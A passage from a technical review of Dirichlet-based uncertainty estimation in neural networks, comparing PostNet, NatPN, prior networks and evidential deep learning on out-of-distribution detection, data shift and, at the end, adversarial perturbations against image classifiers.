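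$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side prevents the network from mapping two different inputs to the same point. This guarantee weakens with depth, since ten layers with $c = 0.5$ may shrink a distance by a factor of about a thousand. It also can't hold for the whole encoder, because any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 16 latent coordinates must map some different images to the same point.

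In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) tested the constraint on NatPN and on a method that replaces the flow with a Gaussian process, a model that bases its uncertainty on distances between points. On toy data, the constraint reduced collapse, and most of the benefit came from the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a collection of medical tissue images.

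The constraint also made the classifiers less accurate on altered inputs. When they were trained on MNIST, accuracy fell on a version with coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that forcing the encoder to retain colour lets irrelevant features interfere with classification. An encoder with task blindness discards colour, so the network can classify a red 7 correctly but miss that its colour is unusual. Retaining colour gives the network a chance to flag the digit but makes it more likely to misclassify it. A system that abstains on flagged inputs could tolerate those errors more easily than one that must always answer.

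The same study tested a gentler alternative, a loss term that rewards the encoder for keeping enough information to reconstruct the input. On toy data, features that didn't help to separate the classes could still collapse completely. The term brought small gains on MNIST and none on CIFAR-100. These results are not very surprising, because the term applies only to training inputs and does little to control where the encoder maps other inputs.

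### Separate training and pretrained encoders

Another option is to train an ordinary classifier first and fit the density to its latent positions afterwards. Training then doesn't push the encoder to pack each class as tightly as the joint loss does, and developers can add the density to a classifier they already have. In earlier tests with PostNet, this helped slightly on one tabular dataset and hurt on the other. In their 2023 study, Charpentier and colleagues found that joint training did better on most measures on CIFAR-100. They also improved NatPN by adding batch normalization after the encoder and by resetting and retraining the encoder's last layer. They attribute this benefit to the difficulty of fitting a density in a high-dimensional latent space, and report that a more powerful density model helps considerably. Joint training worked better when the encoder and the density had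 different learning rates.

Pretraining goes a step further by giving the encoder useful features before joint training starts. The next table shows the results for NatPN with a ResNet50 encoder and CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The detection score uses the evidence and averages over five OOD datasets:

| Pretraining data | Accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 67.3% | 78.5% |
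| All of CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet | 84.2% | 89.1% |

Charpentier and colleagues conclude that pretraining on plenty of high-quality data improves uncertainty estimates. For NatPN, the table supports this only for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-100. Even ImageNet raised the detection score by only about 3 points, not much more than the variation between runs without pretraining. Pretraining on all of CIFAR-100 lowered the score by 9 points compared with no pretraining. Feature collapse may be the reason, since an encoder that has already learned to classify CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy may have discarded features that joint training doesn't restore.

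A larger encoder made a bigger difference. NatPN's detection score rose from 81.8% with ResNet18 to 89.1% with ResNet50, which has about twice as many parameters. Two more recent architectures, EfficientNetV2 and Swin, reached 89.5% and 90.2%. They improved accuracy by about four points over ResNet50 but detection by at most about one.

ImageNet pretraining also makes the distinction between posterior and prior networks less clear. One of the five OOD datasets in these tests, STL10, consists of images taken from ImageNet, so the encoder had probably trained on photographs like those it was later supposed to flag as unfamiliar. Those photographs helped determine which features the network kept, even though nobody labelled them as outliers or trained the network to be uncertain about them. Developers working with motor currents or other specialised measurements may have no comparable dataset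 to pretrain on.

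## Do networks with neither outliers nor density terms do as well?

On small photographs, two Dirichlet networks that use neither outliers nor a density term detected unfamiliar images about as well as PostNet. In the same comparison, they did far better than the prior network on CIFAR-10 but had no consistent lead over it on CIFAR-100. Their losses constrain the output only on the training data, so their ability to detect unfamiliar images must come from how image classifiers happen to respond to features they haven't learned. That response is unreliable, and one of the two methods failed on simple two-dimensional data. The comparison doesn't show that training on outliers is useless, because its prior network largely missed even the kind of outlier it had trained on.

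### The two controls

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a network that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class and adds it to a flat prior of 1. For an input with label $y$, the loss of evidential deep learning is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\|p - e_y\|^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1})).$$

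The first term equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the Dirichlet, $\sum_c \bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)/(\alpha_0+1)$. The network can therefore lower its loss by raising its precision $\alpha_0$. The second term pulls the prediction back towards the flat Dirichlet.

Belief matching, from Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, replaces the squared error with the expected cross-entropy:

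$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[-\ln p_y\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1})).$$

It sets $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, as prior networks do.

Belief matching is the cleaner control because its loss is equivalent to PostNet's. It takes its evidence directly from the network's outputs, whereas PostNet computes evidence from a density, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the density term.

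### What the loss fixes and what it leaves open

Theorem 5.1 of Shen and colleagues gives the output that minimises such a loss on the training distribution. Let $\pi(p)$ be the prior over lists of class probabilities, $P(y \mid p)$ the likelihood of a label, and $v = 1/\lambda$. The ideal prediction is

$$q^*_x(p) \;\propto\; \pi(p)\,\exp\!\big(v\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}[\ln P(y\mid p)]\big).$$

With a flat prior and $P(y{=}c \mid p) = p_c$, the exponential becomes the product of $p_c^{\,v\eta_c(x)}$ over the classes. This product is proportional to the density of $\mathrm{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + v\,\eta(x))$, which is the target for belief matching, PostNet and NatPN. A prior network has the same target wherever its training outliers have zero density. The squared error in evidential deep learning corresponds to a normal likelihood, so that method's target is also fixed but has no simple formula.

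The theorem's fixed target doesn't apply to the version of evidential deep learning that *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) describes. The KL term in that version penalises only evidence for the wrong classes, so nothing limits the evidence for the correct class.

The loss does not constrain the precision on inputs unlike the training data. PostNet's density term constrains it in the latent space, and a prior network's outliers constrain it wherever there are outliers. The two controls have neither, so their precision on such inputs remains unconstrained.

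### The comparison on small images

Shen and colleagues trained all the methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five runs. They used official code and recommended settings where these existed, and the same image encoder for every method on a given dataset. For each OOD test they took 10,000 images, shrunk or enlarged to 32 pixels. The table gives AUROC with mutual information as the score:

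| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 97.5% | 93.6% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| Evidential deep learning | 96.2% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 68.7% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| PostNet | 94.4% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 75.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 72.6% | 79.8% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 73.1% | 61.6% |

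On CIFAR-10, belief matching beat PostNet on all three datasets, though by only a point on TinyImageNet. If PostNet's density term were essential for detection, PostNet should have been well ahead.

On CIFAR-100, there is no clear winner. PostNet did better on house numbers and belief matching did better on the other two datasets, but belief matching's result on house numbers varied by almost 10 points between runs. The ranking also depends on the choice of score. By differential entropy, PostNet was ahead on all three datasets, with 79.4%, 74.7% and 72.0% against 68.5%, 74.2% and 70.2%. These results could support the density term, although the gap on FashionMNIST is tiny.

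Joo and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in 2020. They trained belief matching on CIFAR-100 and plotted its predictive entropy on images of house numbers. The distribution had a clear peak near the maximum, while those for an ordinary softmax network, dropout and an ensemble of five networks did not. They compared plots and gave no AUROC, and predictive entropy doesn't depend on precision. Still, the result suggests that belief matching's good results aren't peculiar to one group's code.

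### A prior network that missed its own outliers

The prior network's low scores are much weaker evidence. On CIFAR-100, it was trained with TinyImageNet as the auxiliary outliers, yet its AUROC on TinyImageNet was only 61.6%. Belief matching, which wasn't trained on those images, scored 10 points higher. An ideal prior network is an optimal detector of the outliers it was trained on, so something must have gone wrong in training. We therefore can't infer from this result how much outliers help when they are used well.

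Batch normalization is the likely cause, since the same study found that removing it improved detection in prior networks. The way Shen and colleagues chose the final version of the network may have added to the problem. The loss fluctuated a lot, which they attribute to a conflict between fitting the ID data and fitting the outliers, so they kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy on ID data doesn't depend on how the network handles outliers, so this rule could easily select a version that handles them poorly.

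Even so, the CIFAR-100 prior network beat both controls on house numbers. It also came first on CIFAR-100 images that the experimenters had damaged, for example by blurring them or shuffling their pixels. Its AUROC there was 72.9% by mutual information, against 64.8% for belief matching and 57.9% for PostNet.

### Precision as free energy

Shen and colleagues explain the success of the controls by comparing them with a detector for ordinary classifiers. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score an input by its free energy, which they compute from the classifier's raw outputs:

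$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}.$$

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. If a Dirichlet network sets $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$, its precision is $\alpha_0(x) = \sum_c e^{z_c}$. The energy is then $E(x) = -\ln\alpha_0(x)$, so energy and precision give the same ranking of inputs from familiar to unfamiliar.

The match extends to training. To use auxiliary outliers, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the cross-entropy,

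$$\tau\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big\},$$

which pushes the energy of ID inputs below one margin and that of outliers above another. Each part has a counterpart in a prior network:

| Dirichlet network | Energy-based detector | Value for $C = 10$, $v = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the precision, $\ln\alpha_0(x)$ | Negative free energy, $-E(x)$ | Depends on the input |
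| Target evidence $v$ on ID data | Margin $m_{\text{in}} = -\ln v$ | −9.2 |
| Flat target, precision $C$, on outliers | Margin $m_{\text{out}} = -\ln C$ | −2.3 |

The energy penalty drops to zero once an input is on the right side of its margin, whereas a KL loss penalises precision that is too high or too low. Otherwise, the two methods train the same quantity towards the same values. On this reading, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient notation for an energy-based detector.

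If that is right, the exact form of the Dirichlet loss shouldn't matter much. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the losses of belief matching, PostNet, NatPN and the prior network with the squared difference between $\ln\alpha$ and the logarithm of the target parameters. Detection was about as good as before.

The size of the target did matter. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, which raises the ideal precision from 20 to 10,010, generally improved average AUROC. One plausible reason is that a higher target leaves more room for unfamiliar images to fall short. Joo and colleagues note that standard initialisation and normalisation keep a network's raw outputs close to zero, which makes the concentration parameters about 1. An untrained network therefore starts near the flat Dirichlet, and training has to raise the correct class's raw output to 9.2 for a target of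 10,001, but only to 2.4 for a target of 11.

### Outliers still help an energy score

Under the energy reading, other experiments are also relevant to whether outliers help. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary classifiers with the energy penalty, using as outliers a large, varied collection of small web images from which they had removed all CIFAR images. The table shows averages over six OOD datasets. The false-positive rate is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

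| ID data | Training | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 91.9% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | With outliers | 98.9% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | No outliers | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | With outliers | 88.5% | 47.6% |

These are large gains. A system that accepted a third of unfamiliar images now accepts one in thirty, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CelebA faces, where a prior network trained with house numbers had done worse than dropout, the AUROC of the energy score rose from 78% to 100%. The comparison by Shen and colleagues is therefore not evidence against training on outliers in general.

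### Where the signal comes from

Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. A gradient step on the cross-entropy raises the correct class's raw output by exactly the total amount it lowers the others. For example, ten outputs that start at 0 might end at 9 for the correct class and −1 for each of the rest. Their sum is still zero, but the sum of their exponentials, which is the precision, has risen from 10 to about 8,100.

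If an unfamiliar image triggers the learned features only half as strongly, the outputs are 4.5 and −0.5. The precision is about 95, but the top class still has a softmax probability of 94%. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had nearly the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which correspond to precisions of about 72,000 and 1,200.

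The argument by Liu and colleagues doesn't prove their claim that the energy score is aligned with the density of the inputs. Cross-entropy doesn't determine the precision, so it cannot force the energy to follow the density. The belief matching loss depends on the precision, so it determines the precision on the training data, but not on other inputs.

The signal also depends more on the familiar features an image lacks than on the strange ones it contains. *COSTARR* (2025) describes a "familiarity hypothesis", according to which scores based on raw outputs reject unknown inputs that lack familiar features but fail on inputs with unexpected ones. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight for each class, so a strange feature with weights near zero barely affects the outputs, however prominent it is. An image of a dog with wheels could therefore get as much evidence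 as one of an ordinary dog.

Joo and colleagues found a milder case. They used belief matching to retrain the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The network was uncertain about images of house numbers and food but confident about photographs from a car dataset, because CIFAR-10 has an automobile class. Calling a car an automobile is correct, so this is hardly a failure of the classifier, but it shows that the network's confidence depended on whether the content was familiar, not on whether the image came from the training distribution.

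### Points in the plane

Familiar features can also be too strong. If an input doubled the raw outputs in the example above to 18 and −2, its precision would be about 66 million. Photographs at the usual pixel scale may rarely produce outputs this large, but inputs with only a few coordinates easily can.

Shen and colleagues trained small networks on three clusters of points in the plane and mapped their uncertainty. Belief matching could not distinguish the region of the data from the space around it, while PostNet, NatPN and the prior network could. They reached the same conclusion after replacing the original losses with the squared difference of logarithms. The difference in this experiment clearly came from the outliers and the density terms.

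The same loss worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on two-dimensional data. This may be because moving a point further beyond its cluster can increase the raw output for that class, whereas a photograph of something new usually lacks the edges and textures that would produce a high output. This explanation is only a conjecture, but it fits the PostNet ablation, where removing the flows made detection on two tabular datasets worse than guessing. Testing belief matching, PostNet and a carefully trained prior network on tabular data would be more informative than another test on house numbers.

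### Close and distant questions

Recent work with language models suggests another limit. Researchers have used evidential deep learning to fine-tune these models on multiple-choice questions, treating each answer option as a class. They usually score uncertainty by vacuity, $C/\alpha_0$, which is 1 when the network has no evidence.

McNamara found that published results had compared ID questions scored with four options against OOD questions scored with five. If the precision stays the same, the fifth option alone raises vacuity by a quarter. She corrected this for Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on the science questions of a dataset called OBQA. These are the AUROC values for standard evidential deep learning with the original code:

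| OOD questions | Four options against five | Four options for both |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.6% | 60.1% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 85.5% | 54.6% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 87.3% | 65.0% |
| MMLU Math | 95.1% | 91.8% |

She introduced the mismatch for MMLU Math on purpose, as a check. She had to drop the CSQA questions whose correct answer was the fifth option in order to match the options, so part of the change on CSQA may come from the different set of questions. The corrected AUROC on ARC-Easy was 49.4% with her own code, no better than guessing.

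So the evidence separated mathematics from science questions, but hardly separated one set of science questions from another. It is debatable whether it should have, since there is little reason for a model that can answer both sets to treat either as unfamiliar, yet AUROC against another dataset scores that as a failure. Still, a developer who trusted the published scores would have expected the method to detect small changes in the questions far better than it does.

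Another recent result casts some doubt on the claim that the details of the loss don't matter. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that, with only five labelled images per CIFAR-100 class, changing how the loss regularises evidence raised AUROC for detecting house numbers from 63.3% to 88.2%. The score was one minus the maximum probability, so the gain may have come from better class probabilities rather than more informative precision. The loss may also matter much more with so few labels than with the full training set.

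Researchers still train evidential networks on outliers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists training with OOD samples as one of the main ways to improve these networks.

### Distilling disagreement

Shen and colleagues argue that the better alternative is to give the network a meaningful target. Their bootstrap distillation trains 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training images, and then fits one Dirichlet network to all their predictions. If $p^{(j)}(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from classifier $j$, the Dirichlet network minimises

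$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(p^{(j)}(x_i)\mid \alpha(x_i)\big).$$

The best Dirichlet is narrow when the classifiers agree on an image and wide when they disagree. Ensemble distillation works the same way, but its classifiers all train on the same images and differ only in their random starting points and the randomness of training.

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation did about as well as belief matching, scoring 97.2% on house numbers, 94.4% on FashionMNIST and 89.6% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it did clearly better than belief matching, scoring 77.9%, 83.3% and 78.2% on the same three datasets, while ensemble distillation scored 78.1%, 79.6% and 76.6%. Unlike the other Dirichlet networks in the study, the bootstrap version also became less uncertain about familiar images as the training set grew, which is how a measure of missing knowledge should behave.

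Bootstrap distillation didn't help everywhere. On the damaged CIFAR-100 images, it scored only 53.4% by mutual information, close to guessing and almost 20 points below the prior network. It also requires 100 extra training runs, although the final network needs only one pass per input. Using fewer classifiers reduced the training needed but weakened detection, especially on CIFAR-100.

Distillation doesn't train the network directly on unfamiliar inputs either. The sum over $i$ covers only training images, so the Dirichlet network learns which of those the classifiers disagree about and has to extend that pattern to new images, such as house numbers. The bootstrap may make the pattern easier to learn, because each training image is left out of the training sets of about 20 of the 100 classifiers, and those classifiers are more likely to disagree about it if it is unusual. In an ordinary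 ensemble, every classifier is trained on every training image, so the classifiers may agree on almost all of them.

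## Does their uncertainty survive realistic shifts in the data?

Posterior networks become less confident on average as images deteriorate, but there is little evidence that their confidence drops more on wrong predictions than on correct ones. On corrupted photographs, PostNet detected its own errors about as well as an ordinary classifier did, and less well than dropout or an ensemble. Two related methods that also score inputs by their latent density did worse than an ordinary classifier on simulated street scenes at dusk and in the rain.

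### When the classes stay the same

A digit classifier has no correct label for a photograph of a shoe, so it should abstain. Many changes in practice are milder, and the inputs look different while the classes stay the same. This happens when a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner or winter arrives. The network may still classify many of these inputs correctly.

Abstaining on everything unfamiliar is then wasteful. Suppose fog lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60%. A detector that rejects every foggy image prevents 40 errors per hundred images but also discards 60 correct predictions. A more useful uncertainty estimate would rise on average as accuracy falls, and among the foggy images it would be higher for the 40 errors than for the 60 correct predictions.

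Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs without taking the classifier into account. It can't predict the classifier's errors that way, because two classifiers can make different mistakes on the same images.

### Average confidence on corrupted images

Charpentier and colleagues, who invented PostNet and NatPN, tested both on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in separate papers. As the corruption got worse, PostNet's confidence fell further than that of any baseline, while its accuracy remained high. The baselines stayed about as confident as before, even though they made more errors. NatPN's confidence also fell faster than that of its baselines. None of the networks trained on corrupted images. The prior networks trained with uniform noise as outliers in the PostNet test and images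 of house numbers in the NatPN test.

The measure of confidence in the NatPN test is a ratio of average precisions:

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_0\big(x_i^{(s)}\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_0\big(x_i^{(0)}\big)},$$

where $x_i^{(s)}$ is test image $i$ at severity $s$ and $x_i^{(0)}$ is the clean image. The PostNet test divides by the average at severity 1 instead, so it leaves out the step from clean to slightly damaged images.

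A few very high values can dominate such an average. Suppose 10 of 100 clean images have a precision of 10,000 and the other 90 have a precision of 100, for an average of 1,090. If the damage lowers the first ten to 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average drops to 190, or 17% of its clean value. This looks like a large loss of confidence, but for 90 of the 100 images the precision gives no sign of the damage.

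The ratio also depends on the scale of each method's precision. The prior network in the NatPN paper had a target evidence of about 100, so with ten classes its precision should lie between 10 and 110, and its ratio can hardly fall below 9%. PostNet's loss pushes the evidence towards 100,000, so its ratio could fall to 0.01%. This difference in range may explain part of PostNet's steeper decline. Taking the logarithm of every precision would flatten the decline without changing which images look most unfamiliar.

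Charpentier and colleagues directly checked whether PostNet's confident predictions on clean images were more often correct. They treated correct predictions as the positives, so random confidence scores would give an AUC-PR equal to the accuracy, which was 84.9% with the VGG16 encoder. Using the largest concentration parameter as the confidence score gave 97.3%, and using the maximum class probability gave 97.8%. PostNet's outputs are therefore useful for identifying its errors on familiar data, although the concentration parameters add nothing to the class probabilities. The same check on the corrupted images would have been more informative than the ratio.

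### Damaged images as a detection test

Shen and colleagues treated CIFAR images with blur, shuffled pixels or altered contrast as another foreign dataset. These are the AUROC values for separating them from clean images by mutual information:

| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 98.8% | 64.8% |
| Evidential deep learning | 98.7% | 50.5% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 98.2% | 53.4% |
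| PostNet | 96.8% | 57.9% |
| Ensemble distillation | 95.7% | 68.4% |
| Prior network, reverse KL | 77.6% | 72.9% |
| NatPN | 14.9% | 53.2% |

Most methods scored close to the maximum on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that they handle realistic shifts, because shuffling an image's pixels is hardly realistic and leaves nothing to recognise. Results were much worse on CIFAR-100, where evidential deep learning did no better than guessing. This may be because a classifier with a hundred classes, and far fewer training images for each, is already unsure about many clean images, so its uncertainty scores for clean and shuffled images overlap. The ranking of the methods on CIFAR-100 is also uncertain, since PostNet's result varied by almost 12 points between runs.

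The prior network's lead on CIFAR-100 didn't come from training on damaged images, since its outliers were ordinary photographs.

A high score in this table isn't always desirable, because the score measures how well a network detects damage, whether or not the damage causes errors. For example, a network loses points for correctly and confidently classifying a horse that is still easy to recognise after a change of contrast.

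### Bike rentals outside summer

A change of season is a more natural kind of shift. Charpentier and colleagues trained NatPN to predict hourly bike rentals from summer data only and used the other three seasons as OOD data. They removed the date, month and season from the inputs because these would have made detection trivial, so NatPN could detect the shift only from the remaining inputs, such as the weather.

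The table shows results for the version that predicts rentals with a normal distribution:

| Season | NatPN, AUC-PR | Ensemble, AUC-PR | Dropout, AUC-PR | NatPN, AUROC | Ensemble, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 55.0% | 42.5% | 15.3% | 87.7% | 81.5% |
| Spring | 23.3% | 21.3% | 13.7% | 68.7% | 67.1% |
| Autumn | 27.8% | 22.0% | 15.1% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

An AUC-PR of 23.3% is low but better than guessing. Summer hours are the positives, and only 15% of the summer data went into the test set. If the test used every hour of the other season, and the seasons are about equally long, guessing would score around 13%. Dropout's scores fit this estimate, since its AUROC of 51% to 54% was close to chance. By this estimate, NatPN's AUC-PR was about four times the chance level for winter and twice the chance level for spring and autumn.

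The pattern makes sense because winter weather rarely resembles summer weather, whereas a warm afternoon in May or October can be just like one in July. NatPN need not flag such an afternoon if people rent bikes as they would in July. The results include a forecast error only for the summer data, so they don't show whether NatPN's evidence was lowest where its forecasts were worst.

A second version of NatPN, which uses a Poisson distribution for the counts, detected the seasons much better, with an AUC-PR of 85.2% for winter, 37.0% for spring and 42.7% for autumn. An ensemble with the same distribution did almost as well (83.9% for winter). But the Poisson version's forecast ranges for summer were much less reliable. Charpentier and colleagues measured the gap between the share of outcomes that fell within each predicted range and the share that should have. This gap was 31.0 for the Poisson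 version and 2.0 for the version with a normal distribution.

Like NatPN's results on CIFAR-10, the winter result depended heavily on settings that barely affected predictions on familiar data. Among the Poisson versions with a forecast error between 49 and 53, AUC-PR for winter ranged from 39% to 85%. The reported version had the highest winter score in the whole grid search, while the version with the lowest forecast error scored 60%.

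### Does uncertainty pick out the errors?

Postels and colleagues tested methods that estimate uncertainty in one pass through a network with fixed weights. PostNet was the only Dirichlet network among them, but three of the others are relevant here:

- DDU fits a Gaussian density for each class to the latent positions of a trained classifier, whose encoder is constrained to preserve distances.
- MIR also fits Gaussians, but trains its encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the input.
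- SNGP has a distance-preserving encoder like DDU's, but replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process instead of adding a density.

They trained all the methods on clean CIFAR images, without outliers, and tested them on the corrupted versions. AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones, not damaged images from clean ones. The paper calls this calibration, although the word usually means that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Evidence isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the usual sense, but it can still rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

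A second metric measures how much accuracy improves when the network answers only the inputs it is most certain about. Let $F(k)$ be the accuracy on the $k$ most certain of $N$ predictions. The area under the lift curve is

$$\text{AULC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{F(k)}{F(N)} - 1,$$

and dividing it by the value for a perfect ranking gives the relative score. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. With four predictions, of which only the third most certain is wrong, the relative score is 0.56. If the most certain prediction is the wrong one, the score is negative.

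| Method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, relative lift | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, relative lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax entropy | 78.2% | 0.71 | 76.2% | 0.60 |
| Dropout | 86.6% | 0.83 | 81.8% | 0.73 |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 0.83 | 82.4% | 0.71 |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 0.77 | 78.8% | 0.62 |
| PostNet | 78.4% | 0.68 | 74.3% | 0.60 |
| MIR | 79.0% | 0.70 | 72.6% | 0.51 |
| DDU | 67.3% | 0.44 | 63.5% | 0.34 |

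PostNet was roughly level with the ordinary classifier, whose entropy takes no extra computation, and clearly behind dropout and the ensemble. For each kind of damage, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean images with all five severities, so a method got credit just for being less certain about the most damaged images, where errors are most common. PostNet's falling average confidence should therefore have helped it, but it gained no clear advantage.

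On CIFAR-100, PostNet also classified only 52.0% of the clean images correctly, compared with 61.0% for the ordinary classifier. Postels and colleagues attribute this to PostNet's small latent space, which was kept small because training became unstable with more than about ten dimensions.

Success on foreign datasets doesn't carry over to this test. Another method in the study, DCU, pretrains its encoder to tell individual images apart and then fits a Gaussian to each class. On the usual OOD benchmark, it separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 88.5% for dropout. But dropout was better at finding errors on corrupted CIFAR-10, scoring 86.6% to DCU's 79.4%.

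In a smaller experiment, Postels and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by up to 180 degrees and varied how strongly each method constrained its encoder. A stronger reconstruction term made MIR better at ranking its errors, but stronger distance constraints brought no clear benefit. No measure of familiarity can catch some of the errors in this test, because a 6 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 9. High confidence is reasonable for such an image, even though the correct label is still 6.

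### Dusk and rain in a simulated town

Postels and colleagues tested a more realistic shift in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks had to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The training images came from four simulated towns at midday. For testing, the researchers lowered the sun in steps until it was below the horizon, and added rain at four increasing strengths. PostNet is missing from this test because its joint training was too unstable to scale to labelling pixels, which is a practical limitation. The table also includes Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs, with the same artificial corruptions used on CIFAR.

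| Method | Corrupted Cityscapes, AUROC | CARLA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax entropy | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Dropout | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| MIR | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| DDU | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Both density methods did worse than softmax entropy, and in CARLA, DDU's uncertainty ranked its errors slightly worse than random guessing. All the networks labelled unshifted scenes about equally well, so poor segmentation can't explain this. SNGP was marginally behind softmax entropy in CARLA, although Postels and colleagues conclude that it was the only method to beat softmax entropy consistently.

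They argue that an input's latent position contains information about whether the prediction is correct, but also much that is unrelated to correctness. A pure density score would rate a wet road at dusk as more uncertain than a distant cyclist at midday because the road is less familiar, even though the cyclist is easier to mislabel. PostNet may have this problem less than DDU, because its loss rewards high density for the correct class and penalises it for the wrong ones. That would fit its better results on corrupted CIFAR images, but those results don't show how it would perform in CARLA.

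Another explanation, given in the paper's appendix, is that methods with fixed weights ignore uncertainty about the weights. The CIFAR results support this, since dropout and ensembles, which vary the weights, did better. But it doesn't fit the CARLA results, where an ordinary network with fixed weights beat dropout and nearly matched the ensemble.

### Outliers or more training data?

None of these experiments gave a prior network outliers from the shifted data. Doing so would probably make it detect the shift. But a network given blurred photographs as outliers would learn to give uncertain predictions for every blurred image, including those it could classify. Suppose the network has ten classes, a target evidence of 100 and an outlier weight of 1. At a level of blur nine times as common among the outliers as in the ordinary training data, the ideal network would give a perfectly recognisable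 cat a precision of 20 and a cat probability of only 55%.

Blurring a labelled photograph doesn't change what it shows, so the developer could add the blurred copies to the ordinary training data with their labels, and the network would learn to classify them instead of rejecting them. Data from new scanners or new seasons needs new labels, which cost more, but a developer who has collected enough winter data to use as outliers can usually also get the bike rental counts that serve as its labels.

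## How easily do small perturbations fool their uncertainty?

On colour photographs, a change too small to notice can make a Dirichlet network's uncertainty worse than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the main study of such attacks, shifting each pixel value by about 1% of its range made four types of network rate images of house numbers as more familiar, on the whole, than photographs from their own dataset. One of the four had been trained with outliers and another had a density term, but both still failed. Networks for handwritten digits held up much better. Undefended networks of other kinds also fail similar tests.

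### Two kinds of attack

Fog degrades an image in the same way whatever network will classify it. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone calculates for a particular network and input in order to cause an error. Kopetzki and colleagues studied two kinds. A label attack aims to change the predicted class. An uncertainty attack aims to raise or lower the network's uncertainty, whatever happens to the class. Both search for the most damaging input within a distance $r$ of the original:

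$$\tilde{x} = \underset{\|x'-x\|_2 \,\le\, r}{\arg\max}\; \ell(x').$$

For a label attack, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $-\ln \bar p_y$. For an uncertainty attack, $\ell$ is the differential entropy of the predicted Dirichlet, with a minus sign if the attacker wants the input to look familiar.

The main method, projected gradient descent, calculates which change to the input would raise $\ell$ fastest, takes a small step in that direction and repeats, staying within the radius $r$. The weaker fast gradient sign method takes a single step. Both need access to the network's weights, although *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) notes that adversarial perturbations often still work when the attacker's access is restricted.

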